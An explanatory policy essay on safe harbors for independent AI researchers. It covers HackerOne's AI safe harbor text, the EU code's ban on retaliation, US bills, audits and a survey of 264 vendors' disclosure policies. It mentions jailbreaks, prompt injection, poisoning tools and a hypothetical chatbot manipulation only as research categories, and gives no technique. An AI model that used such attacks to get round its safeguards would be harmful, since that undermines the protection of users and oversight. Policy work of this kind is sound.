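*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, medical use and legal liability, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to commercial incentives. But the universities' figure was 6%, so the researchers' employer can't explain most of the neglect.

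Strauss and colleagues also write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication, but they don't count such contracts or name a paper that a company blocked. The finding would be important if confirmed, and universities could confirm it by publishing the terms they sign.

Evidence about company money is similarly indirect. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that, at four leading universities, about half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach favorable conclusions. It is reasonable to suspect the same of AI research, but this is an inference from medicine. The two researchers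 who withdrew from the 2017 San Diego study did so because companies funded their projects. This is better evidence, but it involves only two people, and the companies did not make AI models.

Prepublication review inside companies is better documented. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its approval process stricter and sometimes held back papers on generative AI for six months. A former employee said the company had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If the former employee was right, companies can't always be relied on to expose weaknesses in a rival's product.

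An employer may decide what its staff publish in its name. Academics have more freedom, but their universities may object because of legal risk. When NXP threatened to hold liable everyone responsible for the MIFARE paper, Radboud's leaders worried about claims of hundreds of millions, enough to close the university. Some of the researchers said privately that they would leave if the university stopped them from publishing. The rector, a legal scholar, and the university's chairman eventually chose to fight. Jacobs had already refused a nondisclosure agreement that NXP described as a normal condition of working together.

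Birmingham also defended its researcher in court. After losing, it deferred publication and said it was disappointed that the judge had not accepted its defense of academic freedom, according to Security Magazine's *Paper on Volkswagen Anti-Theft Chip Vulnerability Held*. Stanford had been more cautious about its students' cryptography papers in 1977. These cases are known because somebody resisted the pressure. A university that quietly advised a doctoral student to choose another topic would leave no court record, so the known cases probably make universities look more willing to resist than they are.

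Dependence on access may be the greatest pressure on AI researchers in particular. A team that studies a new model every few months needs to keep its account and the early access that lets it publish before others. It is plausible that developers withdraw academics' access because of critical papers, but none of the documented cases described here shows this, and a developer can usually give another reason.

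### What ethics boards and conferences ask of attack papers

American universities must have an ethics board review federally funded research on human subjects. A study that only sends prompts to a model has no human subjects, so the board may have nothing to approve, but that does not mean the work is harmless. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's board had decided that this was not human research. The following year a Linux maintainer banned contributions from the university, and the researchers withdrew their paper from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference.

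Conferences have since taken on more of this work. The IEEE symposium now has an ethics committee, which can recommend rejecting a paper. Under its rules, authors who find a flaw in a real system should protect its users, nearly always by telling the owner. The rules treat 45 to 90 days' notice before publication as reasonable and reserve longer delays for exceptional cases. The owner cannot veto publication, and an author may submit the paper for review before telling the owner, as long as she explains how she plans to do so.

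USENIX joined Felten's lawsuit in 2001 and published the Megamos paper in 2015. Since 2025, it has required every paper at its security conference to discuss ethics. Under its guidelines, authors should consider everyone the research or its publication might affect, including people with no connection to the system's owner. NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist that includes a question about safeguards for released models or data that others could easily misuse.

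These rules are sensible, but they fit security research better than research into other kinds of AI disruption. If a jailbreak has no lasting fix when the 90 days run out, an author can often publish the attack's success rate and share the exact prompts only with reviewers and other researchers. Tools like Glaze and Nightshade depend on the AI company not finding a fix, so a program committee has to decide whether the artist or the company needs protecting.

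## Whether promises not to sue protect researchers

A system owner's promise not to sue is the quickest protection a researcher can get, because it doesn't require legislation. It works well for researchers who test the owner's system, want it fixed and report what they find. It does little for those who want the system to keep failing, and it can't stop other people from suing.

The most detailed promise written for AI is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) announced on January 20, 2026. It is a standard text that HackerOne's customers can adopt. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. HackerOne had pressed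 the department for guidance on AI before writing its own text.

### The HackerOne text, clause by clause

A system owner that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* first declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". This declaration may be the most valuable part of the statement, because several laws depend on whether the owner gave permission. A prosecutor would struggle to charge someone under the CFAA with unauthorized access that the owner had authorized in writing. Permission matters even more in Britain, where researchers have no statutory defense.

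The definition of good-faith research covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". An "unintended outcome" includes biased or offensive answers, which promises about security research usually leave out. The researcher must use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer, and must try to avoid harming individuals or the public, but does not have to avoid harming the system's owner. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) covers only security flaws and requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well. A company with IBM's wording could argue that an embarrassing paper had harmed it.

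The owner then makes three promises. It exempts the research from any terms of service that would interfere with it, though only "on a limited basis", which the text doesn't define. It agrees not to sue the researcher or report her, even if she bypassed technical protections, which rules out a Section 1201 claim like Microsoft's against Storm-2139. If someone else takes her to court, the owner will make it known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and the owner has the information, but it doesn't offer to pay her lawyer.

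These promises cover only systems the company owns or controls, and only research reported to the company while its program is active. If a researcher finds a flaw in a chatbot in May, the company closes its program in June, and she reports the flaw in July, the promises, read literally, don't cover her. They also don't clearly cover someone who tests for a month and finds nothing to report. Either researcher could still point to the opening declaration, which has no reporting condition.

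The text gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith, such as causing unnecessary damage, copying a system to build a competitor, or withholding findings until the owner pays. The last example rightly does not cover the Maltese students, who had already described the flaws when they asked FreeHour about a reward.

The text's biggest omission is protection against account bans, which the 2024 proposal for a safe harbor treated as half of the problem. An owner that waives its terms loses its best excuse for closing a researcher's account, but it does not promise to keep the account open or restore it. Larkfield, the invented company that scores rental applications, could adopt the text and still lock the student out. The text also gives researchers no right to publish and sets no deadline after which they may do so.

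HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers and researchers, fills some gaps. A company can turn off the AI safe harbor only through its HackerOne account manager, and should not withdraw protection from research that already qualified. HackerOne also thinks a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that the two sides should look to best practices if they disagree. But AI testing has few settled practices, and HackerOne names nobody to apply them. Adopting the safe harbor also does not change what a company's program covers, so a company could welcome AI research in general but exclude its main chatbot.

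### Three studies under the HackerOne text

Suppose a hotel chain, an image-generator company and a supplier of police cameras have all adopted the text. Three researchers then do the following hypothetical studies.

| Study | Does the adopter control the system? | Did the researcher report it? | Is it meant to make the system or its users safer? | Protected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting the hotel's chatbot to offer a room rate that doesn't exist | Yes, except perhaps the underlying model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
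| Releasing a poisoning tool to artists | Only for that company's model | No | No | No |
| Driving a patterned car past police cameras | Only partly | No | No | No |

The hotel researcher doesn't book the room, and she reports the flaw to the chain the same week. She is the kind of person HackerOne had in mind. But the chain probably rents its model from an AI developer, and it can't authorize research on another company's model. GitHub, which hosts software projects, handles this problem better in its own bounty program. Before it gives an affected third party details of a report, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit not to sue.

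The second researcher tests her poisoning method on the company's image generator and gives the tool to artists without telling the company, so she fails the reporting condition. Reporting the method first would not be enough to protect the release, because the text requires her to use her results mainly for the safety of the model or its users, and she is using them to help artists keep their work out of the model. Other image-generator companies have promised her nothing. Artists who use the tool aren't testing anything, so the text doesn't cover them either. She could have developed the tool on her own copy of an open model without needing anyone's promise, but she would still have no protection when she released it.

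The third researcher puts a pattern on his own car, drives past the cameras for a week, and publishes how often they misread it so that residents can avoid being tracked. He doesn't report his findings to the supplier because he doesn't want the cameras fixed. If he did report everything, the supplier would have to keep its promises about the parts it controls. But the police operate the cameras and hold the records, and the supplier's promises don't bind them. A supplier's promise not to report someone to the police gives little protection when the police are its customer. In Florida, the pattern might be illegal regardless of what the supplier promised.

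The last two researchers may have done nothing wrong. The text doesn't cover them because, in a safe harbor, the owner gives up its right to sue in exchange for a chance to repair its system. People who don't want the system repaired have nothing to offer in return, so owners are unlikely ever to protect them voluntarily. Protection would have to come from legislators or judges.

### Which companies have made such promises

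HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but a customer can run a bounty program without adopting the safe harbor. No leading AI developer appears to have announced since then that it has adopted it. Adopters get a badge on their program page, so researchers can check companies one at a time.

Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbor could be slow, judging by the older one it introduced in 2022 for ordinary software. In May 2026, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programs visible to its account, of which 171, or 29%, had adopted the older text. pwnkit, which makes a testing tool, keeps its data private, so outsiders can't check the count. Even fewer programs have probably adopted the AI version, because customers have to choose it, whereas HackerOne now switches the older text on by default for new programs.

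CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, asks researchers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw, and not to reveal it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI chooses and commissions its own red teamers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer of foundation models comprehensively protected outside evaluation.

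### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on company policies. They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and classified what the policies covered.

No reporting channel was found at 96 of the 264 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms.

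The researchers also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular flaws. These percentages cover only the policies that mentioned a flaw, so the numbers are small.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
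| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 90% for model extraction comes from nine policies among 264 companies, so it does not show near-universal acceptance. Only three companies, about 1% of the sample, expressly accepted jailbreaks.

Self-interest can explain at most part of the gap between how companies treat extraction and jailbreaks. Extraction takes the company's property, while a jailbreak mostly endangers other people, and Google did mention intellectual property when it explained why it accepts reports of extraction. But companies also accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data. They seem most comfortable with flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they are hard to fix and affect only the user's own session. The second reason is weak if the user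 is asking for help with a cyberattack.

Most of the 264 companies promise researchers no legal protection for reporting flaws of any kind. A safe-harbor clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't, which is roughly 54 companies, or a fifth of the total. Piao and colleagues identified the clauses mainly by their headings, so they may have missed a few.

The policies also poorly match the harm AI systems are known to have done. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists are more likely to report on a racist chatbot than a stolen model.

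The study followed policy changes only until August 2025, so it can't show whether HackerOne's text changed anything. It also left out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, as Eurostar did. A preliminary look suggested that smaller companies using ready-made AI were not yet inviting reports of AI flaws.

### The EU code's ban on retaliation

The strongest written promise to outside evaluators is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The chapter applies only to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign it agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account, which HackerOne's text doesn't mention.

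Evaluators have to meet five conditions. They must not:

- deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

Disclosing a flaw under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat. If other companies had put a similar sentence in their policies, Pen Test Partners might not have faced the suggestion of blackmail.

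A company that has signed normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, or half the usual 90 days. It may ask for longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. A dangerous jailbreak that nobody can fix could meet that test for years, and the measure provides no outside arbitrator to decide when the delay should end.

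Signatories also have to give evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which is far more than an ordinary account offers. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the code's standards.

But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, so the ban on retaliation protects only the people it has accepted. AI for Less Suffering, quoting the Commission's page, lists Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories and says that xAI signed the safety chapter. xAI's signature probably would not have helped Barton-Cooper when he reported his jailbreak, because he had approached the company on his own.

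The code is also voluntary. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that it creates no legally binding obligations and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have a reason not to punish evaluators, because doing so would weaken their claim to be following the code. A punished evaluator could complain to the Commission, but the code itself probably wouldn't give her grounds to sue.

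### Proposals in Congress

No bill before Congress appears to create a safe harbor for independent AI researchers. In a 2024 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman and colleagues suggested adding one to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on researchers' access to social media. They gave a good reason not to rely on companies. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later few had done so.

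Recent bills favor official auditors over outside researchers. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It has sections on independent audits and on retaliation against whistleblowers, but none on outside researchers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the whistleblower protections as covering employees, so they would not help a university researcher who tests a company's model.

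In July, Obernolte followed with a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have the Commerce Department license organizations to assess the very largest developers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That list does not include safe harbors for researchers, so states could probably still pass one. None of the ten state bills that disclose.io examined contains one.

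The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which so far exists only as an outline. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it on November 19. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, but the announcement doesn't mention protecting researchers who haven't been appointed to do this. Another sponsor, Don Beyer, said they were still seeking comments on the text, so anyone who wants a federal safe harbor for AI research could still ask for one.

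The "safe harbors" in some AI proposals would protect companies. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield AI developers from lawsuits in return for disclosing information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A California bill that stalled in 2025 would have given companies some protection from liability if they obtained certification from an independent organization, as Axios reported in *Bill spotlight* (2025). Both proposals might improve safety, but neither was designed to help a researcher whom a company threatens to sue.

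### Promises, statutes and audits compared

| Protection | Who can withdraw it | Whom it binds | Who settles disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HackerOne's text | The owner, for future research | The owner | The two sides, or a court if one of them sues |
| EU code | The company, by leaving the code | Signatories, toward evaluators they accept | Probably the Commission, as part of its oversight |
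| Statutory safe harbor | Legislators | All owners, and prosecutors if the law covers crimes | Courts |
| Audits under the FRONTIER Act | Legislators, though the company can change auditors | Large developers | Mainly the Commerce Department, which would license assessors |

A voluntary promise not to sue protects researchers more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. A company that has publicly authorized research will find it hard to persuade a judge that the same research was a break-in, and courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone reasonably relied on. Companies can also protect kinds of research that legislators haven't considered. But the companies most likely to threaten researchers are the least likely to make such a promise. A company can also withdraw its promise when a finding would hurt it most, so a researcher starting a two-year project can't know whether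 the promise will still be in place when she reports her results.

A statute would solve that problem and bind owners who never agreed to it. Larkfield's student could rely on one against both Larkfield and the city housing office. Portugal's exemption for security research shows that a law can protect researchers without the owner's consent. But legislators would have to define the research, and a definition limited to security flaws would leave out tests for bias. The student might also need a lawyer to use her defense. To discourage threats, the law would have to let judges dismiss weak cases early and make the owner pay her legal costs.

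Even a good statute protecting researchers from lawsuits would probably still let companies ban their accounts, since forcing a company to keep serving someone is a bigger step than stopping it from suing them. Legislators could instead require outside review of bans.

Auditors can see things that outsiders can't, such as models a company uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders need this access because public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Auditors now get access through private contracts, and developers can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Gleave's FAR.AI, told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far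 as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory independent audits but not for a researcher safe harbor.

The FRONTIER Act would make auditors more independent by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. An organization licensed to assess the largest developers could lose its license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act. That would give assessors a strong reason to report problems. However, the developer would still choose and pay its annual auditor.

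Audits would also miss most of the systems that outside researchers have studied. The annual audit would apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor using that definition would not have tested Eurostar's chatbot, Larkfield's scores or an image generator that copies an artist's work.

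Audits therefore can't replace a safe harbor, and Brundage and colleagues recommend both. They want safe harbors to depend on auditors following established best practices, and to leave no gap in liability when something goes wrong. Those conditions are sensible for people with access to a company's secrets. But if they applied to everyone, they would exclude the artist who tested Midjourney with only the access any subscriber has.

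Governments buy many of these systems, so they could better protect researchers without waiting for a new statute. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of public contracts. A city could similarly require its suppliers to adopt a safe harbor, and adopt one itself. According to HackerOne, Britain's Ministry of Defence and the US Postal Service already offer safe harbors for security research. If both the housing office and Larkfield had promised not to sue, the student could report the flaw without first working out which of them controlled the software.
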